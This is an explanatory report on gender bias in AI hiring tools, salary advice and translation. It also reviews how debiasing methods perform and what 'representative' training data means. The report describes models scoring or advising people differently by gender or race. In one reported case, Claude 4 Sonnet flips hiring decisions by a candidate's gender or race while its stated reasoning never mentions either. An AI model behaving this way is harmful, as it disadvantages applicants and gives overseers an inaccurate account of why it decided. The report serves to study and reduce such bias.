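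The two studies also suggest different patterns. In the Bocconi data, women gained as much in female-dominated occupations as they lost in male-dominated ones. A model that assumes women are younger and less experienced would put them at a disadvantage in most jobs that reward seniority, including female-dominated ones such as nursing and teaching. The same model could show both patterns if one test measures how well a candidate seems to fit the job and the other measures how senior she seems.

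### Advice on pay and careers

Chatbots may also affect people's pay by telling them how much to ask for. In October 2026, several news outlets reported that this advice depends on gender. Scripps News' *AI may be shortchanging American women at the negotiating table* (2026) attributes the finding to a Harvard and MIT study of 86,000 AI responses, in which the same job candidate got very different salary advice as a woman and as a man. Broderick's *Study finds AI gives men and women different salary negotiation advice* (2026), also for Scripps, covers the same finding.

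Four days later, Wilson (2026), in *AI negotiation advice steers women toward caregiving benefits*, reported that AI models set lower salary targets for women and pointed them towards benefits for carers. This is probably the same study. If so, the October reports count as one piece of evidence, and the November reports of lower salary recommendations for women, which are based on the Bocconi study, count as a second.

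A low salary recommendation can do harm that a hiring audit would never detect. A woman who treats the chatbot's figure as objective may ask for less, and the employer may give her all she asks for. Nobody has treated her worse than another candidate, and she has no way of knowing what the chatbot would have told a man. However, the average gap in the Bocconi study was 1.6 per cent, which Carrasco Farré describes as far below the actual pay gap. An applicant can also compare the chatbot's figure with published salaries.

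The advice about benefits is harder to judge. Some applicants want help with childcare more than a higher salary, and Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi cite research finding that women on average prefer more flexible jobs. But an average preference is a poor reason to assume that a particular woman has children or would give up pay for shorter hours, and a chatbot could ask her instead.

### When translation changes the applicant's gender

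Translation software can misstate an applicant's gender before anyone scores the application. A reference letter in Turkish or Finnish may use a gender-neutral pronoun for an engineer throughout. In Zahraei and Emami's tests, Google Translate and GPT-4 strongly favoured male pronouns for successful professionals, so a letter recommending a woman could easily reach a foreign employer with male pronouns.

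If the employer's model behaved like those in the Bocconi study, the mistake would raise her score, because those models favoured men for engineering-type jobs with few women. A male nurse whom the software turned into "she" would also gain. Stereotyped translation gives applicants the gender of the majority in their occupation, which is the gender the models scored higher. The mistake can still hurt the applicant if a recruiter notices that the gender in the letter doesn't match the name on the CV and wonders whether the letter is about her. This is an inference from separate experiments on translation and scoring, and the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

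Translated job titles could affect whether people apply for a job in the first place. When Murillo and colleagues had fifteen systems translate Basque job titles into Spanish and French, the results were mostly masculine. In Indian data that Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi used, job advertisements containing certain words had a higher share of women among their applicants, though this correlation does not prove that the words attracted them. In traditional French usage, the masculine *infirmier* ("nurse") can include women, but some people who see it in an advertisement may think the employer wants a man.

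### What invented applicants cannot show

None of these experiments involved real job applicants or hiring decisions. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) stresses that the Bocconi study did not follow any actual recruitment. The study was in English and used the American labour market as its reference.

Rozado's candidates were also more alike than real ones. Their CVs came from similar prompts and matched closely in quality, which isolates the effect of gender but makes it more decisive than it would be among applicants with very different records. Rozado points out that employers do choose among similar people in the final stages of selection, but by then a person has usually interviewed the finalists, so a model's preference between two CVs matters less. The results apply most directly to the first selection, when an employer might let software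 reject hundreds of applications that no one has read. Applicants vary widely in quality at that stage, so gender would mainly decide the cases close to the cut-off.

Simulations also leave out applicants' own choices. In an experiment by the economist Bernd Irlenbusch and co-authors, AI assessment affected who applied. It was most likely to deter women whom the experiment classed as non-competitive. The AI gave these women the strongest evaluations of any group, but they lacked confidence and applied least often. If a screening model deters good women candidates from applying, the shortlist could have too few women even if the model scores women and men identically.

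Most of these studies also don't compare the model with the recruiter it would replace. People have biases too, including about AI. Fortune (2026) describes a test in which two groups of reviewers read the same CV, one under the name Emily and the other under the name James. Both groups knew that the candidate had used AI to write it. Reviewers were 22 per cent more likely to question whether Emily could be trusted, and twice as likely to doubt her ability to do the job. One reviewer excused James because he "just needed a bit of help putting it together". This reaction could matter more to a woman deciding whether to use a chatbot for her CV than the 2.7 per cent in the Bocconi scores. A small, measurable bias in software might be better for an employer than a larger one in people, but to establish that, a study would have to compare the two on the same applications.

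Scale is the main argument for taking small gaps seriously. Carrasco Farré points out that software applies the same difference automatically to thousands or millions of applications. The number of applications does not increase each person's loss, but that loss can grow if many employers use the same model. A woman who falls just below the cutoff at one company will then tend to fall below it at the next, whereas human recruiters differ from one another.

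Showing that these associations have changed hiring decisions would require records of which applicants a system scored, what scores it gave and whom the employers hired. Such records are hard to get, even in court. Bot Mutiny reports that more than 15,000 people have joined a US lawsuit accusing the software company Workday of age bias in hiring. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of them. It also says the plaintiffs have obtained no applicant data from its customers.

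## Can the bias be removed?

Developers can remove some gender associations, but no method tested so far removes all of them without changing anything else the model has learned. The best results come from preventing a model from using gender in one kind of decision, which is a smaller goal than erasing its information about which jobs people associate with women.

Debiasing is any change intended to reduce a stereotyped association. It can alter the text a model learns from or reads, finished word vectors, the training process, the model's internal activity as it runs, or the prompt.

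### Swapping genders in the training text

If a corpus mentions too few female doctors, a program can add sentences about them. In counterfactual data augmentation, the program copies each sentence, swaps words such as "he" and "she" or "father" and "mother", and adds the copy to the corpus. For example, if the corpus contains "The doctor said he would call", the program adds "The doctor said she would call". A variant called counterfactual data substitution swaps the words in part of the text without adding copies.

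In the invented corpus used earlier to explain PMI, "doctor" occurred 900 times near "he" and 300 times near "she". After augmentation, it occurs 1,200 times near each, and the two pronouns are equally common overall. The gap in PMI therefore falls from 0.41 to zero, and nothing in these counts would lead a model that predicts the next word to give "he" a higher probability than "she".

Swapping gendered words works well for sentences that would make equal sense about a man or a woman, but it makes others false or odd. "She gave birth to her second son" becomes "He gave birth to his second daughter", and an English king with six wives becomes a queen with six husbands. A simple word-swapper also changes "grandfathering a regulation" to "grandmothering" it, and may choose wrongly between "his" and "him" when replacing "her". Such errors probably matter more for a language model, which also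 learns facts from its corpus, than for a word embedding.

Swapping also leaves indirect associations unchanged. Suppose "nurse" often occurs near "caring". Augmentation doubles the count for that pair, but it also doubles the counts for both words and for the whole corpus, so their PMI stays the same. To measure the consequences, George, Chew and Needell, in *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, trained GloVe ten times on ordinary web text and ten times on text with substituted genders, then ran WEAT. The first three tests in the table use words or names for men and women. The last three use only adjectives that people consider typical of men or of women, such as "handsome" and "sentimental".

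| Association tested | Median effect size, original text | Median effect size, genders swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Maths or arts, with words for men or women | 0.90 | −0.73 |
| Science or arts, with words for men or women | 0.89 | −0.62 |
| Men's or women's names, with career or home | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| Stereotyped jobs, with stereotyped adjectives | 1.14 | 1.03 |
| Maths or arts, with stereotyped adjectives | 1.31 | 1.38 |
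| Science or arts, with stereotyped adjectives | 1.29 | 1.35 |

Swapping reversed the first two associations, so that maths and science words were closer to words for women. The reversal may be smaller than it looks, because a small difference between the vectors can produce a large WEAT effect size. The associations with adjectives hardly changed.

### Removing gender cues from recommendation letters

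An employer or a medical school can't change a finished model's training text, but it can edit the documents it gives the model. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (Alexander, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 8,992 letters for applicants to an American anaesthesiology training programme. The researchers replaced the applicants' names with placeholders and trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to predict each applicant's gender. It was right 99.9 per cent of the time, because the letters still contained "he", "she" and "Ms". They then changed every male term to its female equivalent, so that all the letters seemed to describe women. When they trained the model again, its accuracy fell to 63.3 per cent.

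Alexander and colleagues call that well above chance. But 69 per cent of the letters were about men, so a program that always answered "male" would have been right more often. A fairer score is the average of the accuracy on letters about women and the accuracy on letters about men. Guessing gives 50 per cent on that score, and DistilBERT reached about 57 per cent. Letters written by people therefore contain hidden gender cues, but these cues seem much weaker than those in the chatbot-written CVs of the Bocconi study, where a program identified the gender with 81 per cent accuracy.

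The cues included "delightful" and "humanitarian" for women and "military" and "humble" for men. When the researchers masked the ten most telling nouns, verbs and adjectives for each gender, DistilBERT's score dropped only to about 56 per cent. With roughly 900 letters in the test set, a change that small could easily be due to chance. Llama 2's score on the paper's main measure, macro F1, fell further, from 0.561 to 0.408, but its accuracy rose to 69 per cent, so it had probably started to answer "male" for nearly every letter.

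Masking also has a drawback for the applicant. "Leadership" was one of the masked words, and readers learn less about a person from a letter that can't mention leadership or military service. The masked sentences can also be ungrammatical, so they suit software better than human readers. Alexander and colleagues had no data on admissions, so it is unknown whether masking would have changed who got a place.

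### Subtracting the gender direction

The best-known method for removing bias from vectors that are already trained comes from Bolukbasi and colleagues. It starts from the gender direction *g*, scaled to length one, and a list of words that should keep their gender. They took 218 such words from dictionary definitions and trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the embedding's three million words and phrases. All other words count as neutral. They acknowledge that the choice is partly subjective, and "rabbi" is one of the difficult cases.

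The next step, called neutralising, subtracts from each neutral word *w* its component along the gender direction and scales the result back to length one:

$$\vec{w}\,'=\frac{\vec{w}-(\vec{w}\cdot\vec{g})\,\vec{g}}{\lVert\vec{w}-(\vec{w}\cdot\vec{g})\,\vec{g}\rVert}$$

The last step, equalising, deals with pairs such as "she" and "he", which may differ in more than gender. It finds the average μ of the two vectors, removes the gender component from that average to get ν, and then places the two words at equal distances on either side of ν:

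$$\vec{\nu}=\vec{\mu}-(\vec{\mu}\cdot\vec{g})\,\vec{g},\qquad \vec{e}\,'=\vec{\nu}\pm\sqrt{1-\lVert\vec{\nu}\rVert^{2}}\;\vec{g}$$

A made-up example with two-number vectors shows why both steps are necessary. The first number is the gender component, positive for female, so *g* is (1, 0). The second number represents everything else.

| Stage | nurse | she | he | nurse · she | nurse · he |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
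| Original | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| After neutralising | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| After equalising | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.70) | (−0.71, 0.70) | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The component of "nurse" along *g* is 0.6. Subtracting it leaves (0, 0.8), which becomes (0, 1) when rescaled to length one. "Nurse" is now closer to "he" than to "she", because "he" has the larger second component. Equalising gives both pronouns the same second component, 0.70, so "nurse" is equally similar to each.

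On the Google News embedding, this treatment reduced the share of stereotyped pairs among the top 150 "she" and "he" analogies from 19 to 6 per cent, while the number of appropriate pairs stayed about the same. Scores on three standard tests of embedding quality changed by at most 0.4 points out of 100. The embedding now completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "physician" instead of "nurse". In the list of the five jobs closest to "softball" rather than "football", "infielder" replaced "receptionist", but "bookkeeper" remained.

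Equalising also removes differences that a program may need. "Grandfather a regulation" is an ordinary phrase and "grandmother a regulation" is not, but the equalised vectors no longer reflect that. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore offered a softer version that balances removing gender against keeping the original similarities between words, though it removed fewer stereotypes.

The fall from 19 to 6 per cent is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test measures gender along the same direction that the method removed from neutral words. After the treatment, the vector from "he" to "she" lies exactly along *g*, and no neutral word has any component along *g*. Any two neutral words must then score zero as a "she" and "he" analogy, whatever else their vectors contain. Because "she" and "he" no longer affect the comparison between neutral words, the search that gives "physician" is just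 returning the nearest neighbour of "doctor" other than "doctor" itself.

### Stereotyped words stay together

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) looked for gender information in the rest of the vector. They tested Bolukbasi and colleagues' treated embedding and a second one by Jieyu Zhao and colleagues. Zhao's team had changed GloVe's training objective so that most of the gender information would collect in the last number of each vector, which a user can then drop.

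In one test, Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that had leaned most towards men before debiasing and the 500 that had leaned most towards women, leaving out words gendered by definition. A program sorted the words into two groups by similarity alone. In a second test, they trained a classifier on 1,000 words to predict which way each had originally leaned, and tested it on 4,000 others. Guessing would be right half the time in either test. They also counted how many of each job title's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male.

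| Test | Google News, before | Google News, after subtraction | Ordinary GloVe | GloVe trained to isolate gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words grouped by original lean | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Original lean predicted by classifier | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation of a job's original lean with its number of male-leaning neighbours | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

"Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The arithmetic of the dot product explains this. The similarity of two words of length one is the sum of a part due to gender and a part due to everything else:

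$$\vec{w}\cdot\vec{v}=(\vec{w}\cdot\vec{g})(\vec{v}\cdot\vec{g})+\vec{w}_{\perp}\cdot\vec{v}_{\perp}$$

The symbol ⊥ marks what remains of each vector after the subtraction. Occupations in Google News had an average gender component of 0.08, ignoring the sign, so gender contributes only 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.0064, to the similarity of two such jobs. Even if two words had strong components of 0.3 each and a similarity of 0.50, neutralising both words would reduce their similarity only to about 0.45. Words that occur in the same contexts therefore keep their neighbours. "Receptionist" and "softball" were an exception because they had little in common apart from gender.

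Gonen and Goldberg conclude that these methods mostly hide the bias. They give the example of a program that learns from biased hiring records to prefer CVs with certain male-leaning words. Because male-leaning words still lie close together, the program could extend that preference to others like them without using the gender direction.

This is a real danger, but the 92.5 per cent figure does not measure how much prejudice is left. The words that leaned male included "rookie", "teammates" and "training camp", and those that leaned female included "bra", "breastfeeding" and "diets". Someone who knew nothing about gender stereotypes could separate many of these words by topic. George and colleagues similarly object that it is unclear how far apart debiased words should be, since a word's ordinary meaning often lets people guess its stereotype. For example, "nurse" and "caregiver" should be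 close together in any useful embedding.

### Methods aimed at indirect associations

George and colleagues tried to separate the stereotyped part of a similarity from the legitimate part by adjusting the co-occurrence counts before training. Suppose a corpus mentions male engineers twice as often as female ones, and calls an engineer "handsome" three times as often when he is a man. If engineers were equally often men and women, "handsome" would occur near "engineer" less often, by a factor of

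$$\frac{\tfrac12\cdot 3+\tfrac12\cdot 1}{\tfrac23\cdot 3+\tfrac13\cdot 1}=\frac{6}{7}$$

The method multiplies the count for this pair by 6/7 and makes similar corrections throughout the corpus. It uses the gender associations of nearby words to estimate whether each engineer is a man or a woman.

The correction reduced the link between stereotyped jobs and stereotyped adjectives from 1.14 to 0.81, while swapping genders had reduced it only to 1.03. The links between adjectives and maths, science or arts fell by less than 0.2, and the results of different training runs overlapped. The quality of the embedding fell only slightly. George and colleagues call the results "modest but suggestive", which seems fair.

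Other researchers have tried to delete whatever a classifier could use to recover gender. *Null It Out* (2020) starts from the observation that removing one direction is rarely enough, because several directions can each reveal part of the same information. Its method trains a linear classifier, which predicts gender from a weighted sum of a vector's numbers, and removes the direction the classifier relied on. It then trains another classifier on what remains, and repeats this until the classifiers can no longer predict gender.

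*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that removing one direction, the line from the average of one gender's vectors to the average of the other's, could do about as well as 35 rounds of the repeated method. Removing only that direction disturbed the rest of the embedding less but gave worse WEAT scores.

*LEACE* (2023) gives the mathematical reason for using averages. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum, and the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. If women's and men's vectors have the same average, every linear classifier gives the two groups the same average score, and training one on the vectors gives it no advantage over one that ignores them. According to *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (2024), LEACE makes the averages equal in a single calculation, with the smallest possible change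 to the vectors. *LEACE* reports that after the method was applied to short biographies encoded by the language model BERT, linear classifiers could do no better than chance at predicting the person's gender.

Other kinds of classifier can still work when the averages are equal. Suppose one of the numbers is 0 for all women, −1 for half of the men and +1 for the other half. Both groups average 0, but the rule "anything far from 0 is a man" is always right. Gonen and Goldberg's classifier could use rules of this kind, so passing the linear test would not guarantee passing theirs.

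*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports erasing gender almost completely from GloVe vectors. Gender becomes harder to recover as the method keeps fewer dimensions, but each discarded dimension may also hold other information.

### Editing internal activity during hiring decisions

A chatbot recomputes its internal vectors, called activations, for each prompt, so a developer can't permanently correct its vector for "nurse". Ordinary post-training changes how a chatbot writes about women and men, but it mostly doesn't target stereotypes. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) instead edited the activations while models decided which job applicants to interview.

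They first ran the models on artificial scenarios that differed in the person's gender and recorded the average activation for women and for men at each layer. The difference between the averages, adjusted for how much each number normally varies and scaled to length one, gave a gender direction *u*. They then found the midpoint *b* between the two groups' average positions along *u*, and moved every activation *v* to that midpoint:

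$$\vec{v}\,'=\vec{v}-(\vec{v}\cdot\vec{u}-b)\,\vec{u}$$

If activations along this direction averaged 5 for women and 3 for men, the edit would set them all to 4. It applies to every word-piece at every layer, and a parallel edit does the same for race. Bolukbasi and colleagues' subtraction would instead set the activations to 0, far from the model's normal values. Karvonen and Marks also tried this subtraction, but it damaged the Gemma 3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

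The test used 111 real CVs from information technology, with names and pronouns changed to signal gender and race. In a simple version of the task, instructions against discrimination kept the gaps in interview rates close to zero. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as a description of Meta's company culture or a demand to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. With the same instructions, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared. They favoured women over men and Black candidates over white ones in all the models tested, and were generally smaller for gender than for race.

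Editing the activations reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every case, and usually below one. The table shows how much the edit reduced general ability, measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and how it changed the share of candidates accepted in a realistic setting.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
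| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The acceptance rates deserve more attention than the MMLU scores. Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't explain the smallest Gemma model's 13.5-point rise. Closing a 12-point gap by raising the lower group adds only 6 points to the average, or 12 if gaps of that size closed for both gender and race. The edit must also have made this model more likely to accept candidates in general, so an employer would have to check the cut-off again after applying it.

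The edit has an advantage over most other remedies because nobody has to know in advance which gender the model favours. In the Bocconi study, models scored women lower in male-dominated occupations, whereas here they favoured women for jobs in information technology. Moving every candidate to the midpoint should help in both cases, though nobody has tried it on the Bocconi CVs.

The edit also reduced the models' preference for candidates who belonged to the alumni network of a historically Black college, a cue that would remain if names were hidden. The researchers had derived the edit from scenarios that never mentioned colleges. They did not run the equivalent test for gender, for example with a women's college.

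Only someone with access to a model's internal numbers can make the edit. Karvonen and Marks applied it to four open models but could not apply it to GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Flash, which showed the same bias. An employer who rents a closed model would need the developer to make the edit.

### Instructions in the prompt

Users of a closed model can still change the prompt, but the results are unreliable. The Bocconi team found that asking for gender neutrality changed almost nothing. Karvonen and Marks tried four instructions, from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement of fair hiring principles, and the gaps appeared with all four.

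Asking for reasoning before the answer did not solve the problem either. It removed the bias that Meta's company description had caused, but the bias came back when the prompt also included an instruction to be highly selective. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs depending on the candidate's gender or race, without ever mentioning either in its reasoning. It accepted one CV under the name Tamika Williams, citing a military background as a sign of discipline. It rejected the same CV under the name Todd Baker, partly on the grounds that a military background might not suit a technology company.

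Employers should audit a model with the prompt they actually use, including the company description and the number of places. Both the model and the instruction would have passed an audit that used the simple version of the task.

### Does removing bias also remove knowledge?

In the draft of the WEAT paper, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) argue against trying to clean the vectors at all. They use "bias" for any regularity that a program learns from data, and "prejudice" for a bias with harmful consequences. Through the same process, a program learns that flowers are pleasant, that most nurses are women and that women belong at home, and nothing in the vectors marks the last as harmful. They conclude that developers can't entirely eliminate prejudice from a system that learns from human culture,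 and must compensate for it.

If stereotypes and facts have the same form, deleting the stereotypes can also delete the facts. The gender scores of occupations in the web embedding closely match the share of women who work in them. After neutralising and equalising, each occupation would be equally close to "he" and "she", and the scores would contain no information about the workforce. Bolukbasi and colleagues' quality tests could not have detected this loss, because they measure word similarity and analogies.

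*Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of methods for making models forget, tries to avoid the problem by separating factual gender information, such as the meaning of "she", from gender bias, such as the link between "nurse" and women. But that link is also a fact about employment. A model without it would be worse at answering questions about the history of nursing or pay gaps between occupations.

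Bolukbasi and colleagues accept that a biased embedding could contain useful statistics, but they recommend that developers "err on the side of neutrality", given the risk that software will amplify stereotypes. Their case is strongest for a component such as word2vec, which anyone can build into a product without knowing what associations it contains. If a classifier can recover 89 per cent of words' original leanings after the subtraction, much of the information is still there, and the loss is smaller than the objection suggests. Critics therefore can't use that result to argue both that debiasing fails and that it destroys useful information.

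Caliskan and colleagues recommend setting explicit rules for acceptable behaviour instead, for example by enforcing a mathematical definition of non-discrimination when a program makes a decision. For hiring, this seems the better approach. A model can encode the fact that most nurses are women and still give John's and Mary's identical CVs the same score, and an employer can check whether it does. A simple way to enforce the rule would be to score each CV twice, as a man's and as a woman's, and average the scores. This would cancel the effect of the stated gender whatever the model had learned, but would not correct for subtler cues to gender in the wording.

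Karvonen and Marks's edit also acts when the model makes a decision, although it changes the model's internal activity. It leaves the trained model unchanged, so a developer can turn the edit on when the model screens CVs and off when someone asks about the history of medicine.

Rules for decisions are harder to apply to stories and translations. Identical CVs from a man and a woman should get the same score, but a story about an engineer has no counterpart to compare it with. To correct a model's stories, developers would first have to decide what share of the engineers should be women.

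## Is text from a male-dominated past objective and representative data?

Old text is good evidence of what people wrote, and fair evidence of what many of them believed. It is weaker evidence about who works as a doctor today, and it cannot show which jobs suit women. Someone who calls such text "objective" or "representative" might mean that it is accurate about any of these things, so readers can mistake a sound argument about one for an argument about another.

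The choice of words matters to developers who want to correct a model's stories and must decide what share of the engineers in them should be women. Some people would say the developers don't need a target, because the proportions in the text are already objective.

### What "objective" could mean

Text can be objective in the sense that it faithfully records what people published, with no later changes. A scanned 1955 newspaper that calls every surgeon "he" is objective in this sense. So is most training text, apart from scanning errors and material that developers wrote or generated for training.

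Giving a true account of the world is a stricter standard. If the city had women surgeons whom the reporters ignored, the newspaper fails it even if the scan is perfect. Comparisons with employment figures test text against this standard. Text reflects how occupations rank by their share of women more accurately than it reflects the size of the differences between them.

"Objective" can also mean free of anyone's values. No newspaper is objective in this sense, since an editor decides which surgeons to cover and a reporter decides whether to mention a surgeon's looks.

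One result from Garg and colleagues shows how the three meanings differ. They measured which adjectives were closer to Asian surnames, most of them Chinese, than to white surnames in embeddings trained on American text from each decade. In 1910, the top ten included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel". This list may well be an accurate record of how Americans wrote about Chinese people, but it is a false description of them and is plainly full of value judgments.

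People who want to remove stereotypes also call their goal objectivity. James Zou worked on both that study and Bolukbasi and colleagues' method for subtracting gender from word vectors. In a talk reported by the trade publication DataIQ, he said that a word embedding, like a dictionary, should be "a more objective version of the world", and that it would be a problem if it implied a nurse has to be a woman. That would misrepresent the word's meaning, but an embedding that treats "nurse" as neutral is less informative about the workforce.

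### Representative of whom?

Calling data "representative" requires saying which population it represents. In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, Chasalow and Levy (2021) describe representativeness as the ability of one thing to stand for another, such as a sample for a population, and conclude that the word "can rarely stand alone".

The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller wrote four papers about the phrase "representative sampling" in 1979 and 1980, covering its use in everyday writing, science and statistics, and the history of the idea from 1895 to 1939. *The William Kruskal Legacy* (Fienberg, Stigler and Tanur, 2007) explains that the papers trace how the theory of probability sampling grew out of a poorly defined notion. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) lists the six uses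 that Kruskal and Mosteller found. The right-hand column applies each use to a corpus that mentions doctors.

| Use of "representative" | What it would mean for the corpus |
|---|---|
| Praise without evidence | Someone calls the corpus representative and gives no reason |
| No selective forces | Nothing made some doctors likelier than others to appear in it |
| Miniature | Men's share of the doctors in the text equals their share of the profession |
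| Typical or ideal case | The text describes the average doctor, or a model one |
| Coverage | Every relevant kind of doctor appears, in whatever proportion |
| Reference to a method | The word stands for a sampling procedure explained elsewhere |

People still often praise datasets as representative without justification. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard quote the documentation of a 2021 dataset drawn from Wikipedia, which calls the dataset representative of "all the possible temporal-sensitive information", though no set of Wikipedia passages could represent all of it.

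Text from a male-dominated past is clearly not free of selective forces. Medical schools turned women away, and editors chose whom to write about. Survey researchers can often correct for uneven selection. Chasalow and Levy describe how, in 1934, the statistician Jerzy Neyman treated representativeness as a property of the sampling method rather than the sample. In modern probability sampling, some people can be more likely to be selected than others, as long as the researcher knows each person's chance and can weight the answers accordingly. But nobody knows a particular woman doctor's chance of appearing in print in 1955, so nobody can calculate the weights needed to correct for the selection.

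People call data representative if it is a miniature of the population or if it covers every group adequately. These two goals can require opposite changes to the same data. Suppose women are 10 per cent of a profession. A miniature with 1,000 people would include 100 women, which may be too few for a program to learn about them reliably. Chasalow and Levy cite work by Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji that instead calls for equal numbers from each group of users, which would mean 500 women. Raising the number from 100 to 500 would improve coverage but make the data less accurate as a miniature.

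The "typical case" is the meaning of "representative" most likely to mislead about gender. If 55 per cent of doctors are men, the typical doctor is a man, and a collection of typical doctors contains no women. Kruskal also studied the word "normal" with Stephen Stigler, and found that it can mean either usual or ideal. "Doctors are normally men" was true in 1955 in the sense of usual, but readers can easily take it in the sense of ideal as well.

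Whether text is representative also depends on the population it is meant to represent. Much online text overrepresents men among its writers and prominent people among its subjects, so it doesn't represent all writers or everyone who has worked. Most future users of a medical chatbot will be patients, and whether the corpus covers their illnesses matters more for them than the share of men among the doctors in it.

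### An archive with two halves

An invented archive shows how a correct count can give a wrong answer. Half of its mentions of doctors date from a period when 90 per cent of doctors were men, and half from a recent period when 55 per cent were. In each period, the archive mentions men and women in proportion to their numbers. Men's share of all the mentions is then

$$0.5\times 90\% + 0.5\times 55\% = 72.5\%$$

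| Population | Men's actual share | Error from using 72.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors mentioned in the archive | 72.5% | None |
| Doctors in the older period | 90% | 17.5 points too low |
| Doctors today | 55% | 17.5 points too high |
| Newly qualified doctors, if 45% are men | 45% | 27.5 points too high |

The figure of 72.5 per cent is an accurate count of the archive, but it doesn't match the share of doctors who are men today or the share at any time the archive covers.

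A larger archive with the same mix would not be more representative. A random sample of 1,000 of these mentions gives a margin of error of about 2.8 percentage points, and a sample of a million gives about 0.09, but the estimate stays near 72.5 per cent. Pollsters learned this in 1936, when the American magazine *Literary Digest* predicted the wrong winner of the presidential election from more than two million replies. According to Chasalow and Levy, the pollster George Gallup blamed the failure on a focus on sample size instead of representativeness.

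The example also favours the archive by assuming that writers paid men and women equal attention. If each male doctor were twice as likely as each female doctor to be mentioned, men would make up 95 per cent of the mentions in the older half and 71 per cent in the recent half, or about 83 per cent overall. That figure would accurately describe the text, but the true average for the two periods would be 72.5 per cent, and the true figure for today would be 55 per cent.

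A language model needn't average the two periods, however. It can use clues in the prompt to judge which period a sentence comes from:

$$P(\text{man})=P(\text{older}\mid\text{prompt})\times 0.90+P(\text{recent}\mid\text{prompt})\times 0.55$$

If the prompt mentions an email, and 95 per cent of such sentences in the archive are recent, the answer falls to about 57 per cent. The archive therefore contains the right information about both periods, and a model that learned it well could answer correctly for either. The 72.5 per cent figure applies only when the prompt gives no clue to the date, as in "The doctor said that". An experiment that changed only the date in a prompt would show how well real chatbots make this distinction.

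Another remedy, used by survey statisticians, is to weight the data to match a known population. To reach 55 per cent men, each man in the archive would count as 0.76 of a person and each woman as 1.64. This corrects the share of women but leaves other differences in place. In the original version of the archive, 62 per cent of the men but only 18 per cent of the women come from the older period, and weighting doesn't change those percentages. A model trained on the weighted text could learn to associate male doctors with house calls and typewriters, and female doctors with email.

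Matching on the period as well would solve that problem, but there is always another characteristic to match. Two genders, thirty specialties and six age groups make 360 combinations, so a miniature of 1,000 doctors would have fewer than three people in each on average. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite researchers who could balance ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, on one attribute at a time, but had too few pictures in some groups when they combined attributes such as race and gender.

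Chasalow and Levy trace the idea of a sample that matches its population in every respect to the statistician Anders Nicolai Kiaer, who in 1897 compared a sample to a small barrel with the same contents as a large one. They call this universal representativeness and point out that it is impossible. They cite a Jorge Luis Borges story in which a group tries to assemble a congress to represent all of humanity and finds that the congress would have to be the world itself.

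### The case for leaving the text alone

The best argument against altering the text begins with the evidence that the association between doctors and men reflects a fact. A pattern that appears in independent sources is usually real, and this one comes from millions of sentences by people who had no common plan and often disagreed with one another. The gender associations of occupations in text also match census data across most of the twentieth century.

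On this view, an engineer who changes the pattern replaces evidence with a preference. A team that decides half of all fictional doctors should be women must then decide about nurses, carpenters and prisoners, and no facts can settle those decisions. The altered text reflects the judgment of one company instead of the prejudices of many authors, and readers who don't know about the change may mistake the company's hopes for a description of the world. The change can also cause historical errors, such as describing a 1955 hospital as full of women surgeons.

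Garg and colleagues' work supports part of this case. They wanted to use the associations to study history, not remove them. In their embeddings, the adjectives linked to Russian surnames changed sharply in the 1950s, at the start of the Cold War. Links between Asian surnames and words for outsiders weakened steadily over the century. In the *New York Times*, words for Islam moved closer to words for terrorism after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and again after the September 2001 attacks. Historians could not have measured these changes if someone had evened out the associations before training.

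This strongly supports keeping a faithful record, but the support for treating text as a true account is weaker. Garg and colleagues warn that text from 1910 may not fully reflect popular attitudes at the time. They use the match with the census to check that the embeddings capture something real, but add that this check is limited because the share of people in a job doesn't fully capture how society sees a group. The Google News embedding also followed popular stereotypes more closely than it followed employment.

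Research that uses word embeddings to study past attitudes is evidence against the claim that the text is free of values, because the method works only if the text contains those attitudes. Historians also record the date of the text behind each result. Someone who asks a chatbot for a story about a doctor usually gets no date, and no warning that some of the text the model was trained on is seventy years old.

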